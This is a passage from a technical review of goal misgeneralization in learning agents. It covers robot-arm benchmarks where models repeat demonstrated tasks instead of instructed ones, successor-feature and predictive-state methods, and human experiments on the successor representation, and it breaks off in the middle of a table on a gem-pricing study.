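Their agent learned by acting, without rewards or demonstrations, and built towers of up to eight cubes. Strong exploration methods didn't complete the eight-cube task once in a billion steps. Using the same number of waypoints for every goal made the agent substantially worse. Because the waypoint and the goal have separate codes in this system, a designer can compare them and see which one the agent is heading for. When an agent trained with TRA or BYOL-γ stops in the square, the designer has no such record and must infer from its behaviour whether it mistook the square for the station or didn't know how to go on.

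## Can tests of unseen combinations tell a wrong goal from a failed attempt?

To tell a wrong goal from a failed attempt, a test has to record where each attempt ended, not only how often attempts succeeded, as OGBench's success rate does. The scene also has to be one where pursuing the wrong goal would lead to a different ending than failing at the right one.

Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to put the blue cube on the blue plate and the green cube on the green plate. It is then told to put the blue cube on the green plate. If it puts the cube on the blue plate, it has competently done the wrong task. If it drops the cube on the floor, its attempt has failed.

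This reading is safe only if the robot had already mastered each part, because a robot that often drops the blue cube will also drop it on the way to the green plate. The combination must be the only new thing in the scene. The blue plate also has to be on the table, or a robot that was heading for it would have nowhere to put the cube, and its wrong goal would look like a failed attempt.

### Cubes and plates

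Yang, Na and colleagues built nearly this test in LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms (*Same Scene, Different Task*, 2026). They used vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The table holds a cube and a plate in each of four colours. The models learned from 50 demonstrations of each same-colour pairing, so the training included picking up every cube and using every plate. The test used the other 12 pairings.

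After standard training, three models succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on the demonstrated pairings, but only 8.4%, 2.8% and 1.1% on new ones. When the task included a third step, pressing a coloured button, none got above 1.1% on new combinations.

Yang and colleagues don't report how often the cube went to the plate of its own colour in these tests. They show one case in which a real robot picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one. A full count would still be hard to interpret, because each cube in the simulation starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so a cube that slips out of the gripper early could land near that plate by accident.

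Yang and colleagues did count the wrong outcomes in another LIBERO scene, where four published models had learned ten tasks. In the demonstrations, for example, the wine bottle went on the rack or on top of the cabinet, but never on the stove. They chose five new pairings of object and place, gave each model 750 attempts, and recorded which task the robot completed first. The table shows the results in per cent.

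| Model | Instructed task | Old task, same object | Old task, same place | Other old task | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 38.1 |
| π0.5 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| π0-FAST | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 33.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 1.9 | 31.3 |

The robots therefore carried out a demonstrated task instead of the instructed one in 41 to 67% of attempts. For π0.5, these cases made up 84% of failures. The last column mixes different kinds of failure. It includes attempts in which the robot never got hold of the object, but it would also include an attempt in which the robot put the cream cheese on the rack, which was neither the instructed task nor a demonstrated one.

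Completing an old task takes skill, so clumsiness alone doesn't explain most of these failures. It's less certain that the robots could have done what they were told. Some evidence that they could comes from CRAFT, a training method from Yang and colleagues. It takes an image from a demonstration, changes the instruction to a new pairing, and uses demonstrations of the skill now required to train the network's internal code for that instruction. In simulation, CRAFT raised success on the new cube-and-plate pairings to between 64% and 84% without any demonstrations of them. On the real robot, success rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 attempts. The simulated figures are somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues used the test results to choose which saved version of each network to report. Still, the original demonstrations clearly contained enough information to learn the skills.

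### Taking away the familiar object

A more direct check is to remove the wrong goal and see whether the robot then pursues the right one. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language*, as part of a larger test with 50 new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. In the full test, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's original training task in 60.9%. For another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%.

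The robots could do the wrong task but may not have been able to do the right one, because some of the target objects had only been in the background during training and others were entirely new. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from the scene in 15 of the tasks and left the instruction unchanged. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. Some of the earlier failures were therefore not due to a lack of skill at the instructed task, although a less cluttered table may also have helped. The other 60% of attempts failed even without the familiar object.

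Fang and colleagues also strengthened the influence of the instruction while the robot was acting. They compared the full model's output with that of a network that received only the images, and enlarged the difference. Suppose the image-only network would move the gripper 10 cm to the left, and the full model would move it 6 cm to the left. The instruction has then shifted the movement 4 cm to the right. Tripling that shift to 12 cm would move the gripper 2 cm to the right.

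With this method, π0.5 completed the old task in 36.2% of attempts, down from 60.9%, but its success at the instructed task rose only from 13.2% to 21.7%. Most of the drop in old-task completions therefore did not turn into successes. Many of these robots seem to have had both a tendency to repeat the old task and too little skill at the new one. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to a version of π0.5 in the cube-and-plate test, where every part had been demonstrated, success on new pairings rose from 46.3% to 66.5%.

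Ordinary LIBERO scores can hide this problem. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, because many scenes reveal the task. In the set where ten tasks share one scene, it succeeded 10% of the time without instructions, a rate a robot could achieve by always doing the same task.

### Two skills in a new order

The RoboCombine benchmark tests whether a robot that has learned skills only separately can perform two of them in sequence, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 19 ordered pairs and gave each policy variant 20 attempts at each pair, or 380 attempts per variant. An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed both tasks in the instructed order.

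The four models tested had average success rates of 83 to 92% on separate skills under standard conditions. If the two halves of a task were independent, even the lowest rate, 83%, would give 69% on the pair. But the best model succeeded in only 10.0% of episodes when it received the whole instruction at once, and the others in less than 3%.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave the models one instruction at a time and switched to the next at the right moment, so the models no longer had to work out which task came next. The best model's success rose to 19.7%, and the others reached between 1.6% and 6.1%. Misunderstanding the sequence was therefore part of the problem, but most attempts failed even with the right instruction at each stage.

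Many attempts failed in the move from the first task to the second. The robots had learned each skill from a standard starting position, but the second task began wherever the first had left the arm and the objects. In a further experiment with a version of π0.5, only 7.5% of the attempts that completed the first task went on to complete the second. Moving the arm back to its standard position between tasks raised this to 30%. Extra training on single skills, starting from positions like those at the end of other skills, raised it to 40%. Neither change altered the instruction, so these look like capability failures. They also show that a new combination can create unfamiliar states even when every skill and object is familiar.

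The same figures imply that the original robot completed the first task in only about 35% of episodes. Its skills were therefore unreliable in these scenes even before the handoff, so a failure on the pair is weak evidence of a wrong goal.

RoboCombine doesn't record which other task a robot completed, so a failure can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained a physical robot on four complete sequences, three of which began with opening a drawer. They then told it to put a persimmon on the left plate and press the stop button. In five attempts, it never began the first step. A robot trained only on separate skills, and given the two instructions one at a time, scored 0.94 out of 1 for progress. The first robot may have gone for the drawer or done nothing useful, but its progress score is zero either way.

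### The right goal with predictions from an old one

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive their goal explicitly. Each agent has a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. A planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a target state.

Nam and colleagues trained the world models on expert recordings of four tasks and tested them on eight variants. In the task Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into place. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to move to a corner without touching the block, and in Stack-T it has to push the block into a different position and orientation. Nam and colleagues checked statistically that the individual positions and movements in the variants were familiar from the recordings, so only their combinations were unusual. The table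 shows planning success rates in per cent.

| World model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, from images | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| DINO-WM, from images | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model, from images | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| Model given the true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 |

The planner has the right target, so a failure here is not a wrong goal in the usual sense. The model with the true positions succeeded at Avoid-T, which suggests that the failures there came from how some networks encoded the images. A poor encoding can also distort the goal, because the planner measures its distance to the target in that encoding. With Stack-T, where the agent has to push the block, even the true positions weren't enough. In another task, success with the true positions fell from 74.0% for inserting a peg to 16.7% for removing it.

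An old goal can also influence a model's predictions. If the expert always moves towards the block, a model can predict every recorded step perfectly while ignoring the action. When a planner uses this model to reach the corner, every action will seem to lead to the same place. Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed and changing the action. The predictions changed less in situations where the expert's goal had strongly limited its behaviour. The insensitivity to the action was only partial, but it means that an agent can have the right goal while the old one still affects its predictions.

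### No direct test of successor features

None of these tests includes an agent built on successor features. RoboCombine, the cube-and-plate tests and Fang and colleagues' tests use models that map images and instructions to movements, and AnyGoal uses world models that predict the next state.

Other tests of new combinations have included such agents. Lawson and colleagues compared a forward-backward agent with imitation in their mazes, but they counted successes and did not record where an agent went when it failed. In their maze experiments, Brown and Young recorded which of two objects an agent reached first, if either, but their agents had no task vector.

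A search of preprints found no study that tested agents using successor features, forward-backward representations or behavioral foundation models for goal misgeneralization on CoinRun, the cheese mazes or a similar standard task. The search did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An agent with a task vector would allow a sharper test than the robots above, because the experimenter can read its goal and replace it. The cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with the cheese moved away from its usual corner, would be a good place to start. The experimenter should exclude mazes where random placement puts the cheese back in the corner or where walls cut it off from the mouse. Mazes where the corner lies on the way to the cheese should also be excluded, since even a mouse with the right goal would reach the corner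 first.

The experimenter would fit the task vector to rewards from the original mazes and then do three things in each test maze:

1. Record whether the mouse reaches the cheese, the corner or neither. Langosco and colleagues used a similar rule in CoinRun, where they counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure and one that missed the coin but reached the end as goal misgeneralization.
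2. Read the task vector by calculating the reward φ·w that it assigns to the cheese and to the corner.
3. Put the mouse back at the start of the same maze with a vector that rewards only the cheese, and leave its features, predictions and policies unchanged.

An agent whose weights rank two goals correctly may still go to the nearer one, as in the coin game, so reading the vector isn't enough by itself. The retest shows whether correcting the vector changes where the agent goes.

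| First attempt | With the correct vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Cheese | The task vector was wrong |
| Corner | Corner | The policies or predictions are at fault |
| Neither | Neither | The mouse lacks the skill, or its predictions are wrong |
| Corner | No vector can separate cheese from corner | The features are too coarse |

If the mouse goes to the corner even with the correct vector, the experimenter can let it follow each stored policy and compare the features it encounters with the predicted ψ. If they match, the predictions are right and the mouse needs another policy. If they don't, the mouse has been choosing its actions based on wrong predictions.

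Suppose that in 100 mazes the mouse first reaches the cheese 40 times, the corner 45 times and neither 15 times. When it is given the correct vector, it ends at the cheese in 40 of the 45 mazes where it had gone to the corner and in 5 of the 15 where it had reached neither, and it still succeeds in the original 40. The wrong vector then explains 45 of the 60 failures, which we could not have learned from the 40% success rate alone.

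*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* includes part of this test, because its ranking loss changes only the task vector. For a forward-backward agent in a medium-sized OGBench maze, the ranking loss raised success from 77.5% to 88.8%, so a better vector removed about half of the failures. But the results don't show whether the failed agents went to another goal or got stuck on the way.

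The retest is harder to interpret when the agent has learned its own features, because nobody knows the correct vector in advance. The experimenter can add labels from mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, or search for a vector that brings the mouse to the cheese. If the search succeeds, the mouse already had the skill. If it fails, the features may still distinguish the cheese from the corner, but the search may have missed the right vector or the mouse may have no policy that uses that distinction.

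## What happens when the state is partly hidden or the world changes?

The mouse in that test sees the whole maze, and the walls don't move while it runs. A robot in a building may not be able to tell where it is, and a door that was open yesterday may be shut today. Either problem can send an agent with the right goal to the wrong place, and a hidden state can also distort the goal itself.

### Describing a hidden state by predictions

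As described earlier, a predictive state representation consists of the probabilities of a few tests, which are possible sequences of future actions and observations. Let Q be these core tests, h the history so far, and p(t|h) the probability that test t's observations will follow its actions. In the linear version that Littman and colleagues study, the core tests determine the probability of every other test:

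p(t|h) = mₜᵀp(Q|h),

where p(Q|h) lists the probabilities of the core tests and mₜ is a list of weights for test t. The weights are the same for every history.

For example, suppose an agent in the dark corridor is in room B or room C. The floor in B is slippery, so a step forward takes the agent to C only half the time. In C, a step forward always ends in a bump against the wall. The agent therefore has one action and two possible observations, bump and no bump. Two core tests are enough:

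| Where the agent is | x: bump on the next step | y: no bump, then a bump |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly in B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Certainly in C | 1 | 0 |
| Equally likely in B or C | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The probability of no bump on the next step is 2y in every row, and the probability of two steps without a bump and then a bump is 0.5y.

After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates each core test q by the rule

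p(q|hao) = p(aoq|h) / p(ao|h).

The numerator is the old probability of a longer test, which consists of the action and observation that just occurred, followed by q. Suppose the agent starts in B, with x = 0 and y = 0.5, and takes a step without a bump. The new x is y/(2y) = 0.5, and the new y is 0.5y/(2y) = 0.25, as in the last row. If the next step produces a bump, the same rule gives x = 1 and y = 0, so the agent must be in C.

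Littman and colleagues prove that n core tests are always enough for an environment with n hidden states. Their example has five places in a row. One action, float, moves the agent one place left or right at random. The other, reset, takes it to the right-hand end and produces a signal only if it was already there. The chance of a signal on reset is 1 just after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. Five core tests are enough to predict this chance exactly. An agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps can't do so, because it loses count of the floats.

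### What a goal over predictions leaves out

A designer can state a goal by weighting each core test, much as a task vector weights features. In the corridor, a weight of 1 on x rewards the agent for being in C. Every term in such a goal refers to something the agent could check by experiment, but the goal can't depend on a difference that never affects an observation.

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an example in which the predictive state omits something the reward depends on. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, earning one point for picking up a load at one end and one for dropping it at the other. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. Its history determines whether it is carrying a load, but carrying one never changes what the agent will observe next, so the predictive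 state leaves this information out.

Baisero and Amato prove that core tests can express a reward exactly if and only if, for each action, the rewards in the hidden states are a weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities in those states. Otherwise, the closest reward they can express is a projection of the original, as with features that can't express a reward. In the corridor, the projection gives a reward of 0.5 at both ends, whether or not the agent is loaded. The best policy for that reward is to go to one end and stay there.

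This policy earned an average of 0.6 in the true task, while random moves earned 1.2 and the best policy earned 4.5. It earned 9.1 under the distorted reward, compared with 2.6 for the policy that was best in the true task. The agent had learned to do the wrong task well, even though the designer had specified the right one. The error isn't obvious from the weights on the core tests. Baisero and Amato found it by converting those weights back into rewards for the hidden states, which requires knowing what those states are.

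Of 63 test problems, most of them classics, 8 fail the condition. Baisero and Amato could solve 6 of the 8, and in 5 of those the distorted reward led to a worse policy. They fix this by adding expected rewards to the predictions that make up the state, so the agent keeps track of its load. This restored the best policy every time. However, the designer has to supply the reward when building the representation, so a later goal that depends on another unobservable fact may need a new representation.

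Behavioral foundation models also do worse when the state is partly hidden. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) adds a memory of past observations and actions to both networks of a forward-backward representation. The backward network's memory matters for the goal because that network supplies the features from which the agent forms its task vector. If the backward network receives only the current observation, no task vector can distinguish a loaded agent from an empty one.

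### One set for all policies

*Successor Feature Sets* joins predictive states to successor features. For each policy π there is a matrix A that turns the predictive state q into the successor features, ψ = Aq. (This version also counts the features of the present step.) For a policy that starts with action a, the matrix is

A = Fₐ + γ Σₒ Aₒ Tₐₒ.

Fₐ gives the immediate features, Tₐₒ updates the state after action a and observation o, and Aₒ is the matrix for whatever the policy does after that observation.

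The successor feature set contains the matrices of all possible policies, including policies that choose at random between others. An algorithm builds the set backwards from the last step by putting every possible action in front of every possible continuation. To pursue a new task w, the agent finds the matrix A in the set with the highest value of w·Aq and takes the first action of the corresponding policy.

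This solves the problem of the robot at the fork, whose stored policies led only to ten apples or ten bottles. The set also contains the policy for the middle track, with seven of each, although nobody trained the robot on a task that needed it. A designer can also request particular totals. The algorithm would find a policy that averages 8.5 apples and 3.5 bottles by choosing at random between the apple track and the middle track, and it would identify eight of each as impossible.

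The difficulty is the number of policies. A policy has to specify an action after every possible series of observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 policies for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over 2 billion for five. Many are not the best for any task and can be left out, but the number needed for an exact solution can still grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps.

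The experiments therefore used an approximation that kept only the most extreme matrices in up to 175 chosen directions. They covered a simulated car on a hill, divided into 144 states, and an 18-by-18 grid. The algorithm had an accurate model of each. Some error always remained in directions the algorithm had not optimized for, and it was larger when there were more features or the agent had less information about its state. A direction can represent a particular task in a particular situation, so the approximation brings back the problem of goals that fall between the stored ones.

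### When a door closes

An agent that knows exactly where it is can still have outdated predictions. Suppose a robot in a hall wants food from a pantry. The short route goes through a passage, and the long route goes through a yard and a garden. With γ = 0.5, the discounted number of visits to the pantry is 0.5 through the passage and 0.25 through the yard, so the robot takes the passage.

Now someone locks the door between the passage and the pantry. The robot's stored predictions are still 0.5 and 0.25, so it walks into the passage and pushes at the door. Each failed push lowers its prediction for the passage. But a robot that learns one step at a time revises its prediction for a room only when it leaves that room, so its prediction for the hall hasn't changed. If someone carries it back to the hall, it will go into the passage again, and only then begin to correct the hall's prediction.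 In a larger building, the robot may need many trips before it starts to correct its prediction for the entrance.

If a door closes, an agent that stores a map of the building can delete one connection and plan a new route immediately. With a successor representation, the closed door affects every visit count that depended on a route through it. People, too, adjust less easily to changed routes than to changed rewards.

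When the robot returns to a dead end, it is still seeking food, because all the weight in its task vector is on food. An onlooker could mistake this for a liking for the passage. The designer can also test for such a liking by moving the weight to a tool in the yard. The robot will then go to the yard at once, which it wouldn't do if it were attached to the passage. In the cheese-maze test, this failure would look like a mouse that goes to the corner even with the correct vector. More experience of the locked door will fix the failure without any change to the goal.

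### Averaging over different worlds

Predictions can also be wrong because the agent learned them in several worlds at once. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) studied forward-backward representations trained on recordings from many layouts with different door and wall positions. The agent saw only its own coordinates.

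Suppose the pantry door is open in half the recorded buildings and locked in the other half. To an agent that can't tell the buildings apart, this looks like a single door that opens on half of all attempts. If v is the value of pushing it, then v = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × v, so v is about 0.67. That is better than any detour, and a failed push doesn't change the agent's estimate, so it will push forever in a building where the door is locked.

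Bobrin and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in a four-room grid, where the ordinary forward-backward agent tried to walk through walls. Even on layouts from its training data, it scored only 0.25, compared with 0.18 for random moves.

Their first remedy, Belief-FB, gives the agent an estimate of which world it is in. A transformer network takes a set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action and the next state, and compresses them into a list of numbers, h. It learns by predicting next states, without rewards or labels for the worlds. The forward network then receives h together with the task vector. In a new world, the agent first needs a short recording of random exploration, from which the transformer calculates h.

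The second method, Rotation-FB, also changes which tasks the agent practises. It draws task vectors from a cone around h rather than from all directions, so that different worlds use different parts of the space of task vectors. This reduces interference, but it also makes a task vector depend on the world as well as the goal. A designer who reads one would have to separate the information about the world from the information about the task.

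The table gives average scores in the worlds the agents trained in before the slash and in new worlds after it. HILP is the method whose features reflect how many steps apart two states are. The agent in the last row received a label for each training world instead of inferring h.

| Method | Four rooms | Point in a maze | Ant in wind | Robot arm, changed friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
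| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
| World label | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |

With labels, the agent did best in familiar worlds and almost completely failed in new ones. A label identifies a world but doesn't show how it resembles the others, whereas the inferred h captures those resemblances. In the ant experiment, the values of h lay close to a circle that matched the wind direction, including directions from a quarter of the compass that the agent had never encountered.

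In the four rooms and the maze, the transformer performed poorly when it received less than about one episode of exploration, and longer recordings didn't improve performance further. More varied training data helped, up to about 25 layouts.

Bobrin and colleagues also prove a limit on the agent's loss. This limit includes the worst approximation error over all the training worlds. Adding a world can't reduce that error, though more data can reduce other errors. They prove that with separate cones, the limit depends only on the largest group of worlds that share a cone. But this proof assumes that each cone has its own parameters, whereas their agent uses the same networks for all cones.

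They acknowledge that they tested few kinds of change, and that random exploration may miss the one door that matters in a complicated building. The method also assumes that the world stays the same throughout an episode. If someone locks the door after the agent has calculated h, the agent's estimate is as outdated as the hall robot's visit counts.

### Separate weights for the goal and the world

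Robust successor features, from Nikulski and colleagues, represent the world as explicitly as the goal. The value of an action is

Q = pᵀτw.

Here w is the task vector, p describes how the world behaves, and τ is the agent's learned table of predictions. The method assumes that each transition's probability is a weighted sum of known transition features, with p as the weights. For example, a floor on which 80% of steps go the right way is an equal mixture of a 65% floor and a 95% floor, so p = (0.5, 0.5).

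When the agent uses predictions from one world in another, the formula is exact only for the first step. After that, it calculates future value as if the old world had returned. Suppose the robot in the hall knows that the pantry door is locked, and has stored one policy for the open door and another for the locked door. The formula correctly gives the locked-door policy a value of 0.25, by way of the yard. But it still gives the open-door policy 0.5, by way of the passage, because the first step only leads into the passage and the calculation then treats the door as open. The robot therefore chooses the open-door policy. At the door, it predicts that this push will fail but the next will succeed, so it keeps pushing.

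This is why their guarantee requires all the stored worlds to resemble the present one. The agent's loss is at most

2/(1−γ) × [φ_max × min(‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1−γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖/(1−γ)² × max κ + ‖w‖ρ].

Here z is the task vector of a stored task, κ (between 0 and 2) limits how far that task's transition probabilities differ from the present ones, and ρ is the error in the learned τ. The minimum and maximum run over the stored tasks. If all the worlds are the same, κ is zero and only the familiar terms for reward and prediction error remain. In the example, the locked-door policy makes the first term zero, but the open-door policy makes the second term large.

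The second term quickly becomes too large to be useful. If γ is 0.9 and φ_max and the length of w are both 1, values lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. A κ of only 0.01 adds 18 to the limit.

The experiments used the grid of 12 squares where the agent sometimes slips sideways. Nikulski and colleagues compared their full agent with universal successor features and with two reduced versions of the agent, each trained with only one kind of variation. They then tested all four agents on 620 combinations of slipperiness and step penalty.

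| Agent | What varied in training | Average error in values | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Both | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | Both | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reduced version | Step penalty only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Reduced version | Slipperiness only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

Universal successor features were most accurate when slipperiness was close to the average of the training worlds, which is the averaging that Bobrin and colleagues describe. The last row shows that an agent can make large errors in value and still choose well, because it only has to rank its actions correctly. In this grid, training on different floors helped more than training on different penalties.

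In another experiment, the agents had to estimate w and p in new worlds, and returns over the first 50 steps rose in every world with robust successor features but only in some with the other versions. An agent can estimate both without confusing the goal with the world, because it can fit w to the rewards it receives and p to the transitions it observes. But this requires features for both rewards and transitions, which Nikulski and colleagues supplied by hand. They leave learning these features to future work, and note that the assumption of weighted sums may fail in complex continuous settings such as robot control.

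## How do people and animals carry old knowledge over to new goals?

An agent that stores its goal and its knowledge of the world in separate weights can update one without changing the other. Nobody can read such weights in a person, but an experimenter can change either the rewards or the routes after someone has learned a task and see which change the person adapts to better.

### Changed rewards and changed sequences

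Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran tests of this kind in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the basic version, in which participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Suppose the sequence A, B, C earns 10 and the sequence D, E, F earns 1. Starting at A is then better than starting at D.

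The participants next saw only the last two pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes. In one condition, the rewards had swapped, so C earned 1 and F earned 10. In the other, the last pictures had swapped, so B led to F and E led to C, but C still earned 10 and F still earned 1. They then chose between starting at A and starting at D. D was the better start in both conditions, but they had to work this out without seeing either full sequence again.

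Suppose an agent has learned a successor representation with γ = 0.5. M(A,C) and M(D,F) are both 0.5, so A is worth 5 and D is worth 0.5. When the rewards swap, the agent multiplies the same visit counts by the new rewards and gets 0.5 for A and 5 for D. When the last pictures swap, it corrects the rows for B and E but not those for A and D, just as the robot at the locked pantry door didn't correct its prediction for the hall. The agent therefore still values A at 5 and D at 0.5.

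| Agent | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after last pictures swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A | A |
| Successor representation | D | A |
| Model-based | D | D |

In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. A purely model-free agent would do equally badly at both, and a purely model-based agent would do equally well at both. A mixture of a successor representation and model-based planning fitted people's choices best. The successor representation explains why people did worse with changed sequences, and the planning explains why they still had some success with them. Momennejad and colleagues call the result a subtler notion of habit. Someone who still chooses A after the pictures swap wants the larger reward and knows where it is, but has an outdated expectation of where A leads.

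### Three ways to update the predictions

Russek and colleagues used simulations to compare three versions of the successor representation, which differ in how they learn M. The first, the version that fails above, learns from experience one step at a time.

The second keeps a record of which state follows which under the current policy, and recalculates M from that record when it has to choose. It would pass the test with the swapped pictures, because A leads to B and B now leads to F. But the record covers only what the current policy does, so M still leaves out places this policy avoids.

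The third version stores individual steps from the past and replays them between decisions. After learning that M(B,F) is now 1, it might replay the old step from A to B. This gives M(A,F) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though the agent has not been back to A. This version can adapt to every kind of change in the simulations if it replays enough steps and considers the best next action at each one.

A person who correctly switches to D may therefore have planned at the moment of choice or replayed old steps beforehand, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

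### A maze that keeps changing

People in that test could not travel the changed route from the start, but rats and people could in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022). The maze was a square of 100 platforms with a hidden goal that never moved. Nine rats ran through a real maze, two metres across, for chocolate milk. Eighteen people moved through a virtual copy for money, in fog that hid all but the neighbouring platforms.

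After training on the complete square, the rats and people went through the same 25 layouts, each with some platforms missing but with the same goal. They had ten 45-second trials per layout, from starting points that required more and more roundabout routes.

De Cothi and colleagues compared these routes with three agents. They made each agent follow the route that a rat or person had actually taken, and calculated how likely the agent was to choose each step. The successor representation agent best matched 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free agent fitted worst overall.

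A successor representation handles a missing platform badly at first, but it does eventually adapt. When de Cothi and colleagues let the agents choose their own routes, the successor agent initially made much the same mistakes as the model-free agent, then learned to avoid the dead ends within a few trials. The model-based agent noted each missing platform and searched for the shortest remaining route. It reached the goal more often than people did in the first five trials on a layout, but not significantly more often in the last five. People therefore adapted to the changed routes, but more slowly than an ideal planner.

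People seemed to plan when a layout was new. Their paths were closer to the model-based agent's in the first five trials and to the successor agent's in the last five. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning takes effort, so people switch to stored predictions once these are good enough. However, the later trials also had longer and more complicated routes, so we can't tell whether practice or difficulty caused the shift.

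The comparison also included only one kind of planner, which remembered every gap it had seen and searched without error. A person who plans but forgets some gaps would also do worse than that planner and might look more like the successor agent.

### A reward off the usual path

A successor representation can also miss a new reward in a place its policy avoids, like the food at the end of the side passage. Suppose one door leads to a room with two cupboards, and another leads to a room with a drawer. The first cupboard contains 2 coins, the second is empty, and the drawer contains 3. An agent learns to go to the drawer, and to open the first cupboard if it is ever in the other room. If someone then puts 10 coins in the second cupboard and shows them to the agent, the agent still values the first door at 2 (ignoring discounting) and goes to the drawer, whereas a planner would go to the second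 cupboard.

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) gave people this test along with the earlier ones. The 520 participants, half of them high-risk drinkers, learned the best of four paths through a virtual bar or apartment. They then started partway along the paths and encountered a change, before returning to the beginning to choose a path again.

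As in the earlier study, people adapted much better to a changed reward than to changed transitions, with estimated odds of switching to the new best path about 25 times as high. But they adapted about as well to a reward in a place they had learned to avoid as to other changed rewards. An ordinary successor representation doesn't predict this.

One possible explanation is that people plan, but learn about rewards faster than they learn about transitions. This would produce the difference that Momennejad and colleagues found even if people used no successor representation. They had proposed the test with the avoided place to rule this out, because such a planner should pass it, and people in the new experiment did pass.

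The other explanation is that people store visit counts for someone who chooses at random instead of for their own policy. In the example, the counts for the two cupboards would both be 0.5. The first door would be worth 1 before the change and 6 afterwards, so the agent would correctly switch to it. Such counts can still lead to the wrong choice. If the second cupboard received only 3.5 coins, the first door would be worth 2.75, and the agent would miss the extra half coin.

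Musial and colleagues prefer this second explanation. They fitted several models to the choices and scored the fits, with lower scores being better. When each model also included some model-free learning, the best version with random-policy counts scored 125.8 on average, and the planner with two learning speeds scored 130.9. People also chose faster after changed transitions (552 milliseconds) than after changed rewards (599 milliseconds), whereas a planner would have to search through the possible paths in both cases.

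But the scores are close, and Musial and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They acknowledge that they can't rule out the planner. They also had everyone try each path once at the start, which may have encouraged people to store the paths evenly.

The difference between changed rewards and changed transitions was smaller in the bar than in the apartment, for both high-risk and low-risk drinkers. Musial and colleagues attribute this to people making more model-free choices in places they associate with alcohol.

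### Four cities and three gems

The experiments so far changed one reward or one route. Generalized policy improvement predicts that people given an entirely new set of weights will evaluate their old solutions by the new weights and take the best one. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman first tested this in 2021, in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*. According to *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, people in the 2021 study's two-step decision task mapped policies they had already learned onto new situations.

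Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. Their 38 participants played a game in a brain scanner. Each trial began with the prices of three kinds of gem, which could be negative. The participant then chose one of four cities, each with a fixed number of each kind of gem, and earned the total value of that city's gems at those prices. The gem counts are the features φ and the prices are the task vector w.

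| City | Gem 1 | Gem 2 | Gem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 120 | 50 | 110 |
| City 2 | 90 | 80 | 190 |
| City 3 | 140 | 150 | 40 |
| City 4 | 60 | 200 | 20 |

In training, the prices were (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 0) or (−2, 1, 0). City 1 was best for the first and third, and City 4 for the other two. Cities 2 and 3 were never best. After each choice, the participants saw the city's gems and their profit. They then received four new sets of prices, mixed in with the old ones, and saw no results for the new ones. The table shows what each city would have paid.

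| New prices | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
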